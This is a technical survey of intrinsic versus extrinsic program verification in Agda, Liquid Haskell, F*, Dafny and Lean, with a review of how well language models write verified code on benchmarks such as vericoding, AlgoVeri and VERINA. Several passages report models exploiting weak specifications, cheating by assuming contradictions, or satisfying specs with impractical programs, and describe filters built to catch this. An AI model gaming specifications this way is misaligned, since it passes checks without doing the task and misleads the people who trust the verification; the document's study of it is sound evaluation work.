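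This works well as long as the program and the index follow the same recursion. When they don't, as in Swierstra's fast reversal, Agda rejects the obvious program. This is one expert's experience, but the problem comes from how Agda compares types, so other users will encounter it too.

Agda is equally suitable for extrinsic proofs. Its functions must terminate, so the logic can unfold them, and a programmer can write plain functions on plain lists and prove theorems about those functions afterwards.

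### Liquid Haskell

Liquid Haskell adds refinement types to Haskell. Programmers write the refinements in special comments, so the Haskell compiler can still compile the program without them. An SMT solver checks the refinements. The solver has no definitions of Haskell functions by default, so the user has to choose which ones to make available in the logic.

Liquid Haskell can bring a function into its logic in two ways. The first is to define it as a measure, which is a function with one argument, one equation for each constructor of the argument's type, and only simple operations on the right-hand side. The length of a list can be defined this way, and Liquid Haskell reasons about measures automatically. For other functions, the annotation `reflect` copies the function's body into the logic as an equation, which makes separate theorems about the function possible. A reflected function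 must be total and terminating, and it may use only functions that the logic already contains (Hetzenberger, Moser and Zuleger, 2025, *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*). These conditions rule out `collatz`.

Two papers happen to prove the same property of the same function, one in each style. Hetzenberger and colleagues put the length of two joined lists in the result type:

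```
{-@ concat :: l1:List a -> l2:List a
           -> {r:List a | len r = len l1 + len l2} @-}
```

Liquid Haskell verifies this without any proof or reflection. van Brügge (2024), in *Liquid Amortization*, keeps the type plain, reflects the function and states the property as a theorem. Written out in full, the proof has seven equations and one use of the induction hypothesis. An option that makes Liquid Haskell unfold definitions by itself reduces it to two lines:

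```
lengthP [] _        = trivial
lengthP (_ : xs) ys = trivial ? lengthP xs ys
```

The `?` operator adds another fact to the proof, here the theorem for the shorter list. The two F* versions of `append` differ in the same way.

The advantage reverses for harder properties. Hetzenberger and colleagues verified several randomized algorithms, including one that merges two heaps (trees that keep the smallest element at the top) by tossing a coin at each step. Its type specifies that the result contains exactly the elements of both inputs, and that the expected number of steps is at most the sum of the logarithms of the inputs' sizes. Liquid Haskell verifies this with only a few calls to lemmas about logarithms, and the whole development is 122 lines long.

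The other main example is the zip tree, a search tree that uses random numbers to stay balanced. The solver could no longer handle the conditions that came from the types, so this example uses extrinsic proofs. The correctness proof took 591 lines, and the proof of expected running time took 7,539. Most of the difference from the other example comes from the mathematics, since the two algorithms need different proofs. But the zip tree still shows the common practice of putting a property in the type if the solver can prove it there and writing a theorem if it can't.

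*Refinement-Types Driven Development* (Domínguez and Spiwack, 2025) tries Liquid Haskell on a common problem for compiler writers, which is how to substitute into an expression without changing what its variables refer to. For example, `λx.y` is a function that ignores its argument `x` and returns `y`. Naively replacing `y` with `x` gives `λx.x`, which returns its argument instead. A correct substitution first renames the function's own variable. The foil, an existing Haskell library, prevents such mistakes with indexed types, but designing it took some ingenuity, and users have to convert values explicitly when the set of known variables grows.

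Domínguez and Spiwack wrote the specification as refinements instead. The type of `substitute` requires every free variable of the result (one that no enclosing function introduces) to belong to a given set. They didn't have to change the implementation. They also didn't need explicit conversions, because the solver can prove that if an expression's variables all belong to a set, they also belong to any superset.

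They then removed the renaming step on purpose, and Liquid Haskell reported no error. The wrong result `λx.x` has no free variables, so it satisfies the type. The foil rules out this bug. The types did not enforce the rule that a program must never add a variable to the set if it is already there. This rule concerns the order of operations, and Liquid Haskell's logic has no natural way to express it. They solved this with an abstract type that hides the set and lets programs extend it only through a function that also does the renaming.

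Both papers report other limits. Domínguez and Spiwack chose to assume the type of a function that produces fresh names instead of checking it, because Liquid Haskell has little built-in understanding of a library operation the function uses. They also think the technology isn't yet ready for everyday programming. Liquid Haskell excludes quantifiers from refinements to keep the solver predictable, so van Brügge couldn't write "for some constant" in one. To prove that adding an element to a stack takes constant time on average, he had to guess the constant, which was 2. He would also have preferred an indexed data type for one of his heaps, but Liquid Haskell didn't support the necessary Haskell features well.

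### F*

F* has the widest choice of notation for a specification. Besides refinement types and lemmas, it has contracts, as in this factorial function, adapted from Swamy and colleagues:

```
let rec factorial (n:int)
  : Pure int (requires n >= 0) (ensures fun result -> result > 0)
  = match n with
    | 0 -> 1
    | _ -> n * factorial (n - 1)
```

The same function also has the type `nat -> pos`, which restricts the input to natural numbers and the output to positive ones. The two forms are close because F* infers a contract for pure code and checks that this contract implies the type the programmer wrote. A lemma is also a function with a contract. An F* programmer who moves a property between the styles therefore keeps the same formulas and solver.

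Programmers can state a property of a pure function in its type or in a separate lemma, and F*'s textbook uses that freedom even for stateful programs. F*'s *A First Model of Computational Effects* models a stateful step as a pure function from a state to a result and a new state. It then proves separate lemmas about the function that runs one step after another. A faulty version of this function that gives the second step the original state, instead of the one the first step produced, still has the right type. But it violates the lemma that running a step and then just returning its result is the same as running the step alone.

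F*'s *Structure of this book* recommends Pulse for real programs with side effects. Pulse is a language inside F* that supports mutable memory and concurrency, and its functions have contracts that describe the memory they use. So F* programmers typically use contracts for stateful code, and a mixture of refinements and lemmas for the pure functions used in those contracts.

Experts' working habits fit this description. *What's in a Proof?* (Jain, Barke and colleagues, 2025) recorded eight experts, four using F* and four using Verus, working on small tasks such as binary search. Six of the eight had designed or maintained the language they used. The paper describes the F* style as intrinsic, with code and proof intermixed, and notes that the guarantees of the functions a program calls are often enough to complete its proof. If those guarantees aren't enough, the programmer usually calls a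 lemma.

The F* experts spent 55 to 65% of their time on specification and proof, and 20 to 40% on the program. They moved between the two throughout a session, and many were still changing the program in the session's last quarter. They tended to postpone difficult proofs with `admit` or `assume`, two of the F* constructs that accept a claim without proof.

The study doesn't show which style is faster. Binary search took the F* experts 45 minutes on average and the Verus experts 12, but the Verus experts were given a correct program and only had to verify it. The F* experts had to write the program too, because the researchers found program and proof too hard to separate in F*. On another task, finding the common elements of two arrays, the Verus experts were slower despite this help, because Verus needed much more proof code.

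### Dafny

Dafny looks more like a mainstream language, with loops, arrays and assignments. Most of its types are simple, and the specification is usually a contract next to the function's signature. Dafny also has two kinds of function, which callers see differently. A method is a procedure that may change memory. A function, in Dafny's sense, is a mathematical function without side effects. *Software Specification*, a university course, uses absolute value to show the difference:

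```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures 0 <= y
{ if x < 0 { return -x; } else { return x; } }

function abs(x: int): int
{ if x < 0 then -x else x }
```

After the call `v := Abs(3)`, Dafny can prove that `v` is at least 0 but not that `v` is 3, because it verifies a caller using only the method's contract, not its body. A method that always returned 7 would satisfy the same contract. Dafny can prove `abs(3) == 3` immediately because `abs` is a function, and Dafny uses the bodies of functions in proofs.

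A Dafny specification may mention functions but not methods, so a separate lemma can be about `abs` but not about `Abs`:

```
lemma AbsTwice(x: int)
  ensures abs(abs(x)) == abs(x)
{ }
```

The division is the same as in F*, where pure functions can have lemmas and stateful code needs a contract. The programmer can connect the function and the method by strengthening the method's postcondition to `y == abs(x)`. Every lemma about the function then applies to the method's result. Verified Dafny programs often define the right answer with a simple function, prove lemmas about that function, and use a contract to require a faster method to return the same answer.

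Dafny hides a method's body from its callers, so a caller's proof doesn't depend on how the method works. But if the programmer omits the postcondition, Dafny treats it as `true`, and the caller's proof can't assume anything about the result.

Even a function's body is only partly visible to the solver. The solver could unfold a recursive function forever, so Dafny gives each call a limited amount of "fuel" and uses one unit per unfolding. The fuel normally allows two unfoldings when proving an assertion and one when using that assertion later. A fact that needs more unfoldings may require a lemma with its own induction. The programmer can also make a function opaque, which hides its body until the programmer reveals it in a proof. *Visibility of logical functions* describes a stricter rule in Creusot, a verifier for Rust, where logical functions are opaque outside their own module unless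 the programmer opens them.

Dafny finds most proofs by working backwards from the postcondition. Suppose a program must end with `z > 0` and its last step is `z := y + 1`. Then `y + 1 > 0` must hold before that step. Repeating this for each step gives the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true at the start for the program to end correctly. The solver then checks that the stated precondition implies it. A loop has no fixed number of steps, so the programmer must supply an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after each pass through it. According to Dafny's guide for beginners, this approach shifts the work from writing correct code to writing correct annotations, which is easier.

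Verus uses contracts and loop invariants in much the same way, so the study of Verus experts by Jain and colleagues gives some indication of how much work remains. The experts spent about 60% of their time on proofs, even though they already had the program. To isolate a problem, they commented out parts of the code and specification and worked on one piece at a time.

Dafny can also put properties in types. Dafny's *Types* describes subset types, the language's version of refinement types. A programmer can use a subset type to define even numbers once instead of repeating the condition in every contract.

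### Lean

Most verified Lean code consists of plain functions and separate theorems, which programmers prove with commands called tactics. This extrinsic style suits Lean because Lean's logic can unfold ordinary functions, and because most theorems in its large library are about plain types such as lists and natural numbers.

Still, Lean programmers use precise types in everyday code. The expression `xs[i]` for an array element requires a proof that `i` is less than the size of `xs`. Lean tries to find this proof by itself, often from a test in the program:

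```
def firstOr (xs : Array Nat) (d : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : 0 < xs.size then xs[0] else d
```

Lean accepts `xs[0]` because `h` is a proof that the array is non-empty. Without the test, Lean would report an error. The programmer could instead write `xs[0]?`, which returns an optional value and needs no proof.

Lean also supports indexed data types, and its programming textbook calls the length-indexed list their "hello world". But the vector type in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, is a subtype that pairs an ordinary list with a proof of its length. Proofs about vectors can therefore reuse theorems about lists. For example, to prove that two vectors are equal if their elements are equal at every position, the source code shown on LeanSearch splits each vector into its list and its length proof, then applies the corresponding theorem about lists.

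But someone has to write these connecting proofs. A contributor on Lean's Zulip forum noticed that lists and vectors both have a `map` function but not the same lemmas about it. The contributor could define new vector functions using the list versions and derive the vector lemmas from the list lemmas, or define the functions directly on vectors and prove the two versions equivalent. Either way, the library needs a second set of lemmas for the more precise type.

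Lean also restricts which functions a proof can unfold. A programmer can mark a function as `partial` if it may run forever, as the Collatz function might. Lean then compiles the function but hides its body from the logic, so no separate theorem can establish more about its result than its type guarantees. *Partiality in a Total Type Theory*, a blog series about Lean, explains an alternative from Mathlib, which represents a computation that may not return as a mathematical object. Programmers can prove theorems about this object even if the computation never finishes.

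*Part 3* of the series uses the idea to define a small imperative language inside Lean. A program in this language is data, and a function defines what the program does to memory. A contract is then an ordinary theorem about that function. *Part 3* uses such theorems to prove that an integer division program terminates and returns the correct result.

Lean's standard library has applied the same approach to Lean's own imperative code since 2025. Lean programmers can write loops and assignments, which the compiler translates into pure functions. The user supplies the loop invariants, and a tactic called `mvcgen` reduces a contract about such code to conditions that no longer mention the program. These conditions resemble those that Dafny sends to its solver. But in Lean the contract is extrinsic, because it is a theorem that someone can state long after writing the code, without changing the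 code's type.

### The five languages side by side

| Language | Usual place for the specification | How the proof is found | What a separate theorem can unfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Indexed data types, or theorems | Type checker computes; programmer writes the rest | Functions that pass the termination check |
| Liquid Haskell | Refinements in comments | SMT solver; programmer writes harder proofs | Measures and reflected functions |
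| F* | Refinements, contracts and lemmas | SMT solver; programmer calls lemmas | Pure, terminating functions; some stateful code through a pure model |
| Dafny | Contracts | SMT solver; programmer adds invariants and lemmas | Functions, but not methods |
| Lean | Theorems about plain functions | Programmer, with tactics | Functions not marked `partial` |

The table shows how each language is usually used, but each also permits other styles. For example, a Dafny program made of functions and lemmas is extrinsic, and a Lean program that returns subtypes is intrinsic. Comparing Dafny with Lean therefore doesn't isolate the effect of intrinsic or extrinsic style. If a model verifies more programs in Dafny than in Lean, the reason could be the SMT solver, the libraries, or the amount of code in each language in the model's training data. F* and Liquid Haskell would allow a fairer test, because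 a researcher could give a model the same function and property in both styles with the same checker.

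## How often do language models succeed in each setting?

Lean's separate theorems can't have been the main obstacle for models writing verified code. The best-known success rates, from September 2025, seem to favour the intrinsic style, because models did far better with Dafny's contracts than with Lean's theorems. But by May 2026 an agent had solved 95% of a large sample of the same Lean tasks.

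### The vericoding benchmark of 2025

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on more than 2,000 tasks in each of Dafny, Verus and Lean. Together, the models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest individual score in Dafny, at 67.5%, and GPT-5 had the highest in Verus, at 30.9%, and Lean, at 17.9%.

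The tasks behind these percentages aren't equally hard, because the machine-translated specifications don't always require the same thing in each language. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the longest increasing subsequence. The problem is to find the largest number of elements one can pick from a list, in order, so that each is greater than the one before. For `[3; 1; 4; 2; 5]` the answer is 3. The benchmark's Lean version requires the right answer, but its Dafny and Verus versions require only that the result lie between 0 and the length of the list, so a function that always returns 0 satisfies them.

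Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions from every language and source. They judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and that another 15% were poor translations. Weak specifications can inflate a score considerably. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a set of Python problems that also supplied part of the vericoding benchmark. The share of verified solutions rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications. On a filtered set of tasks, with several attempts allowed, training raised the share from 9.7% to 31.1%.

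The overall Lean score would be about 33% without the tasks that state their specifications as Hoare triples, the contracts for imperative code that Lean users prove with `mvcgen`. These 603 tasks, about a quarter of the Lean total, come from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. In Lean, 7.6% of them were solved by at least one model, compared with 52.5% of a smaller set of 59 NumPy tasks. In Dafny, the models did about equally well on both sets, so the larger set is probably not much harder in itself. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the low Lean result to `mvcgen` being too new for the models to have seen much of it.

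This result suggests that an unfamiliar notation can lower a model's success rate by about 45 percentage points within one language, nearly as much as the 55-point gap between Dafny and Lean. It isn't a comparison of intrinsic and extrinsic verification, because Hoare triples in Lean are still separate theorems.

### AlgoVeri: matched specifications

Zhao and colleagues built the AlgoVeri benchmark to make results in Dafny, Verus and Lean comparable. It has 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, including sorting, heaps, red-black trees and maximum flow. Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications by hand, giving each one the same meaning in all three languages. For the longest increasing subsequence, for example, every version requires that some increasing subsequence have the returned length and that none be longer.

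The procedure resembles that of the vericoding benchmark, except that the model also receives a description of the algorithm. Gemini-3 Flash had up to 15 rounds per task to repair its solution using the verifier's error messages, and GPT-5.3 Codex had up to eight.

A verified program may still use the wrong algorithm. For instance, bubble sort satisfies the same specification as merge sort. Union-Find, a data structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, is correct even without the shortcut that makes it fast. AlgoVeri therefore filters verified solutions with another model, which compares each one with the description. The filter rejects solutions that implement a different algorithm, call a library function that already does the job, or cheat, for example by assuming a contradiction.

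| | GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | GPT-5.3 Codex, after filter | Gemini-3 Flash, verified | Gemini-3 Flash, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 49.4% | 42.9% | 55.8% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 14.3% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 23.4% | 11.7% | 9.1% | 7.8% |

Dafny keeps a large lead, so weak specifications can't explain all of its advantage. Contracts do not seem to be the reason for its success, because Verus also uses them and its results are much closer to Lean's than to Dafny's. Codex verified 18 algorithms in Lean and 11 in Verus, while Gemini verified 7 in Lean and 20 in Verus. Of the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested, five did better in Verus than in Lean, and two did better in Lean.

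The filter removed half of Codex's Lean solutions, leaving Codex with nine algorithms each in Lean and Verus. It may have removed so many because Lean's large library offers more ready-made functions to call. The filtered rates are less certain than the verified ones because they depend on a model's judgement.

Gemini's errors differed by language. In Dafny, it fixed most syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic of the proof. Its success rate there nearly tripled between the initial attempt and the last round. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end. Verus code has to obey Rust's rules as well as the verifier's, so stating a fact about an array index may require explicitly converting a machine integer to a mathematical one. In Lean, Gemini often cited lemmas and tactics that don't exist, and often failed to apply real ones correctly.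 None of these difficulties depends mainly on where the specification is. On the hardest graph algorithms, which need invariants about the whole graph, success was close to zero in all three languages.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their matched specifications are not idiomatic Lean, which may make the Lean proofs harder.

The Lean tasks don't force a model to write an extrinsic proof, either. The paper includes a complete Lean solution to a simple search problem, which is to find the first position in a sorted array whose element is at least as large as a target. In outline, with `FirstAtLeast` as shorthand for the specification:

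```
def findFrom (a : Array Int) (t : Int) (i : Nat) ... :
    {r : Nat // FirstAtLeast a t r} := ...
```

def search (a : Array Int) (t : Int) ... : Nat :=
  (findFrom a t 0 ...).val

theorem search_correct ... :
    FirstAtLeast a t (search a t ...) :=
  (findFrom a t 0 ...).property
```

The solution provides the plain function and separate theorem that the task requires. But `findFrom` does both the search and the proof, and its result type contains the specification. `search` discards the proof, and the theorem retrieves it. F*'s `sort_plain` used the same technique. A Lean success rate can therefore include intrinsic proofs as well as extrinsic ones.

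### GPT-5 on Idris

Neither the vericoding benchmark nor AlgoVeri covers F*, Agda or Liquid Haskell. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on Idris, a dependently typed language similar to Agda, using 56 exercises from Exercism, a website for practising programming. GPT-5 solved 22 of them on its first attempt, or 23 judging by the gains reported for later attempts. On the exercises that also exist for other languages, it solved 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang.

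Li and Krishnamachari then tried several ways of helping GPT-5. Returning the website's failed tests raised the total to 27, and access to the Idris reference manual raised it to 34. The model did best, solving 54 of the 56, when they compiled each program, ran the tests and gave it any error messages, for up to 20 rounds.

The study didn't measure verification, so this result is less encouraging for intrinsic verification than it looks. A solution counted if it passed Exercism's tests, and no proof was required. Most of the exercises can't require dependent types, since 50 of the 56 also exist for Python. The two that Li and Krishnamachari print have ordinary types. One applies a function to every element of a list, with type `(a -> b) -> List a -> List b`. The other turns one string into another.

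The study shows the effect of an unfamiliar language. GitHub has about 2,300 Idris repositories and 24 million Python ones. GPT-5's most common errors were names that it hadn't defined (123 cases) and names that the compiler could interpret in more than one way (111). Only 11 errors were type mismatches. Compiler messages are well suited to correcting naming errors like these. Agda, with about 3,000 repositories, would probably cause similar trouble at first, but the Idris results don't show how well a model would handle a hard proof inside a type.

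### What newer agents achieve

The 2025 scores are now mostly out of date, at least for Lean. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% in the original setup without reasoning before its answers, only slightly more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 solved in 2025. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason, keep its earlier attempts in the conversation and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% of the tasks within 10 calls and 95.0% within 50. On the hardest group, arithmetic on very large numbers, its success rate rose from 9.7% to 87.1%.

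Weaker models gained less, with GPT-5.4-mini reaching 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 38.1%. Tan also raised Lean success on a small pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% by changing the setup without changing the underlying model.

Yao's 70-point improvement is larger than the original gap between Dafny and Lean, and the specifications stayed in separate theorems. Yao didn't run the same agent on the Dafny versions, so we can't tell whether Lean has caught up.

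Yao's tasks include all 189 from VERINA, an earlier Lean benchmark, and GPT-5.4 solved 96.3% of these. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 59 to 77% on VERINA for models including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their test was stricter. Agents can meet some of VERINA's specifications with impractical programs, such as those that take exponential time, so Li and colleagues added an instruction about the algorithm or running time and rejected solutions that ignored it. They also used different agents, with a limit of $30 and three hours per task, so the instruction may not account for the whole difference.

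Under the same rule, the models solved 31 to 48% of AlgoVeri's tasks in Lean. In the original AlgoVeri experiment, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 12% in Lean after the filter and 43% in Dafny. The best Lean agents of August 2026 therefore do about as well as GPT-5.3 Codex did in Dafny, though the two studies gave the models different tools and budgets. Li and colleagues also built tasks from 108 real software libraries. These tasks require several functions to work together, and the models solved only 9 to 22% of them.

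Agents do better when the program already exists and only the proof is missing. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested this on 100 theorems from 11 Lean projects, including compilers and type systems. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, proved 99 of them at low effort and all 100 at very high effort. Excluding proofs that rely on lemmas the projects never fully proved, or on other additions to Lean's logic, reduces the counts to 87 and 89.

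The agent software had a large effect here too. At the same effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 93 of the theorems when run in Codex, OpenAI's agent, but only 67 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. A comparison of two verification styles could easily be misleading if the agent suits one of them better.

Published scores for Verus are much lower. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, has 946 programming-contest problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote code that passed the tests for 92% of them. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that even when GPT-5.5 was given the specification and working code and had to add only the Verus proof, it succeeded on just 14%. That figure is for a single attempt, so it isn't comparable with the Lean agents' scores. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) notes that on the complete task, GPT-5.5 scored 5.5% on the LeetCode problems and Claude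 Opus 4.7 scored 1.9%.

### Is intrinsic code easier for models?

The main evidence that it is comes from Dafny's lead on matched specifications. Several other differences between the languages could produce the same lead.

Solver automation is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference between the Dafny and Lean results. But Dafny has both solver automation and contracts, so comparing it with Lean can't separate the effects of the two. Verus also has both, and its poor results suggest that the combination isn't enough for a high success rate.

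Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did badly in Lean because they had learned it mainly from mathematics rather than from verified programs. They also point out that Verus is newer than Dafny and that models have seen less of it. In a small study in *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into the language of Why3, a verification tool that uses contracts and automatic provers, and allowed up to ten repairs. The model succeeded on all but bubble sort. About half of its errors came from not knowing Why3's libraries, and another 30% were syntax errors. In one case it cited a library that doesn't exist, much as Gemini cited nonexistent lemmas in Lean, even though Why3's contracts are closer to Dafny's style.

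A model can make syntax errors even when its approach to the proof is correct, as the persistent errors in Verus show. Models can fix many of these errors using compiler messages, so a language may seem much easier after 20 attempts than after one.

Scores also depend on how difficult the specifications are to satisfy. AlgoVeri controls for this across languages, but most scores come from different collections of tasks, which vary widely in difficulty. *Vero* (2026) reports results for 43 software projects. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, writing both code and proofs, satisfied all 191 specifications in a project on arithmetic and none of the 82 in a project on Dedekind reals, a construction of the real numbers. When given the code, it satisfied 189 of the arithmetic specifications and still none of those on Dedekind reals. A benchmark can therefore have almost any average, depending on how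 many projects of each kind it includes.

The measurements therefore support the claim that models without much help did better with Dafny than with Verus or Lean, but they don't establish that intrinsic code is easier.

### An experiment that would isolate style

None of these studies gave a model the same property in both styles, in one language and with one checker, but F* would allow that comparison. For quicksort, one version of the task would supply the type of `sort_intrinsic`, and the other would supply the plain type of `sort` and the statement of `sort_correct`. The model would write the rest in each version.

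Both versions would come with the same libraries, auxiliary lemmas, instructions and budget. A filter like AlgoVeri's would check that the model had used the same algorithm in both, since the model might otherwise choose an easier program for one version.

The hardest part is stopping the model from converting one style into the other. It could answer the intrinsic version with a plain function, a lemma and a one-line wrapper, or answer the extrinsic version as the Lean search solution did. If the experimenter allows this, they can still learn whether the position of the specification affects the model's answer, and count how often the model switches. To compare the proofs themselves, they would have to forbid the wrappers. The ban should cover only the property under test, not all refinement types, because F* needs one on `partition` to accept that quicksort terminates.

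The choice of properties could also determine the result. Double reversal would favour lemmas, and a separate lemma about a function that may run forever can't be stated in F*. The main comparison should use properties that relate a single input to its output. It should include some that the solver can prove alone and some that need several lemmas, because in Liquid Haskell types seemed to have the advantage on easier proofs and theorems on harder ones.

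The experiment would need more tasks than AlgoVeri has, or repeated attempts at each. With 77 tasks and one attempt per task, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Using the same tasks for both styles would help, since a hard algorithm is hard in both versions.

Even this design would not control for a model's familiarity with each style. Expert F* code usually mixes program and proof, so a model trained on it may have had more practice with the intrinsic version. Running the same experiment in Lean, where most verified code is extrinsic, would help check this. If models did better with the intrinsic version in F* but worse with it in Lean, familiarity would be a likelier explanation than the style itself.

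## Should a model write the program and the proof together?

A model can develop the program and the proof together even when the specification is a theorem separate from the program. Two systems from 2026 take this approach and report large gains from developing the two together.

### Why an awkward program needs awkward lemmas

Most AI systems for verified code write the program first and then look for a proof. If the proof fails, the model patches it, then perhaps the program, and tries again. Li and colleagues, who developed the P³ method, argue that this order wastes effort because the program largely determines which lemmas the proof needs.

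Their example is a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty list. The specification requires that the result be in the list and that no element exceed it. Here are two Lean versions:

```
def listMaxA : (xs : List Int) → xs ≠ [] → Int
  | [a], _ => a
  | a :: b :: rs, _ => max a (listMaxA (b :: rs) (by simp))

def listMaxB (xs : List Int) (h : xs ≠ []) : Int :=
  xs.foldl max xs.head!
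```

`listMaxA` compares the first element with the largest of the rest. (`by simp` proves that the rest isn't empty.) `listMaxB` uses the library function `foldl` to go through the list from left to right, keeping the largest element so far in an accumulator that starts as the first element.

The proof for `listMaxA` follows its recursion. Suppose `m` is the right answer for the rest of the list. Then `max a m` is either `a` or `m`, so it is in the list, and it is at least as large as every element. The specification itself serves as the induction hypothesis.

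For `listMaxB`, that induction fails. Partway through `[3, 1, 4]`, the accumulator holds 3 and only `[4]` remains. A fact about the largest element of `[4]` doesn't account for the 3. The proof needs a more general lemma that, for any starting value `init` and list `ys`, the result is in `init :: ys` and is at least as large as every element in it. In the paper's source code, the proof takes 34 lines for `listMaxB` and 19 for `listMaxA`. A model that has already written the fold must either find the lemma or rewrite the program.

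The even-number filter with an accumulator had the same problem, and the intrinsic style doesn't remove it. If a model wrote the fold as its own recursive function in F*, the type would have to include the general lemma:

```
val max_from (acc:int) (ys:list int)
  : m:int { mem m (acc :: ys) /\
            (forall z. mem z (acc :: ys) ==> z <= m) }
```

The model also could not attach this condition to an existing library function. Jain and colleagues observed one F* expert rewriting the library's `filter` function because its specification was too weak.

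### P³: planning both before writing either

P³ makes the model write a plan before any Lean code. The plan restates the specification and any required algorithm, then describes the program's structure, the library functions and lemmas to use, and the proof's structure, including invariants and auxiliary lemmas. The model proposes several plans, rejects any that wouldn't satisfy the specification, and picks the one it expects to need the smallest proof. In the example, a plan that uses the fold has to list the general lemma, so the extra work is visible before the model chooses a plan.

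The model then writes the whole program and a proof outline with `sorry` in the gaps, and fills the gaps using Lean's error messages. It repairs small errors immediately, but has to plan again if the proof needs an algorithm, invariant or major lemma that isn't in the plan.

Li and colleagues compared P³ with two baselines. In one, they gave the model Lean tools but no strategy, and in the other, they told it to finish the program before starting the proof. P³ solved the most tasks in all 12 combinations of four models and three benchmarks, beating the better baseline by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points.

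Perhaps any kind of planning would have helped. To test this, Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 with a fourth method, which let it plan the program but forbade it to think about invariants or lemmas in advance:

| Benchmark | No strategy | Program, then proof | Planned program, then proof | Joint plan (P³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (189 tasks) | 68.8% | 68.3% | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| AlgoVeri (77 tasks) | 39.0% | 40.3% | 44.8% | 48.1% |
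| Lean4Commit0 (108 tasks) | 13.9% | 17.6% | 13.9% | 22.2% |

The joint plan beat the program-only plan by nine tasks on VERINA, nine on Lean4Commit0 and two or three on AlgoVeri. Each method ran only once per task, so the AlgoVeri difference could easily be due to chance.

The gain was largest on Lean4Commit0, the benchmark drawn from real software libraries, where some theorems relate several functions. In a task based on a configuration library, for example, looking up a key immediately after setting it must return the new value. Planning the programs alone didn't help on this benchmark, perhaps because individually reasonable functions can be hard to connect in one proof. Properties that relate several functions don't fit naturally into the result type of a single function, so joint planning seems to help most where the intrinsic style is least useful.

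On VERINA and AlgoVeri, models using P³ threw away both the program and the proof and started again in 5 to 12% of runs, compared with 19 to 35% for models that wrote the program first. P³ also cost 3 to 40% less than the cheaper baseline on the most expensive quarter of tasks, but it was not consistently cheaper on tasks that every method solved.

One AlgoVeri task is to delete an element from a red-black tree, a search tree that keeps itself balanced. The program-first method reached 6,344 lines without finishing when it tried to modify the tree directly, but needed only 1,176 when it rebuilt the tree. P³ compared sketches of both approaches, chose to rebuild, and finished in 1,105 lines, so its advantage here came almost entirely from choosing the right program.

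### Growing a key-value store along with its proof

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel et al., 2026) applied joint development to larger programs, such as distributed key-value stores, which keep copies of their data on several machines. Messages between the machines can arrive in different orders, so even simple guarantees are hard to prove, such as that clients always see their own latest writes. The system, IDS, receives a specification of such a guarantee in Rocq and extends the program and proof in small steps. Rocq checks the file after each step. `Admitted`, Rocq's counterpart of `sorry`, marks the unfinished parts.

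The paper illustrates this with a function that tests whether every element of a list is less than `n`. The agent first handles the empty list, where the answer is `true`, and proves that case. For a longer list, the function compares the first element with `n` and, if the element is smaller, calls itself on the rest. In the agent's first attempt, the function also does this when the element is not smaller. The program type-checks, but the lemma for this case is false because the function would return `true` for the list `[5]` with `n = 3`. The agent changes the branch to `false`, and the proof succeeds.

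Rocq would have accepted the faulty branch as long as its lemma was marked `Admitted`. Checking a partial file therefore finds mistakes only where the agent has attempted the proof, which is a good reason to attempt each proof soon after writing the code.

If a proof stalls, a second agent suggests helper lemmas or a new design. The redesign mattered for Chapar, a published specification of causal consistency, which requires that nobody see an update before the updates it depends on. In the first design, each machine's state was one large object, so the lemma about delivering a message had to cover every key and every message at once. In the new design, each key had its own entry recording the sender and the dependencies, so the lemma could be split into manageable parts. IDS produced the finished 3,037-line file in 10 hours for $148, while the original proof by experts took 9 to 12 months.

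IDS met all seven specifications in at least two of three runs. By the same measure, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 each met two. When Agarwal and colleagues removed joint development from IDS, it met only one. On VERINA's much smaller tasks, the same change reduced the number solved from 176 to 160 out of 189. Three runs per specification is a small sample, but joint development appears to matter much more for a system with dozens of lemmas than for a single function.

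### Feedback during generation

Detailed error messages mattered even more. Normally, IDS shows the agent the statement it still has to prove and the facts available at that point. When it reported only whether Rocq had accepted the file, no key-value specification succeeded in more than one of three runs, and the VERINA total fell to 110.

The two styles tend to give the model different feedback. Suppose a model forgets to call `sorted_concat` in `sort_intrinsic`. As soon as the model checks the function, F* reports that it can't prove that the result has the required type and points to the expression, but it doesn't name the missing lemma. In a separate Lean or Rocq proof, the model would see an open goal with its hypotheses, which gives it more information. But it sees the goal only once it starts the proof, and until then the plain `sort` compiles without errors.

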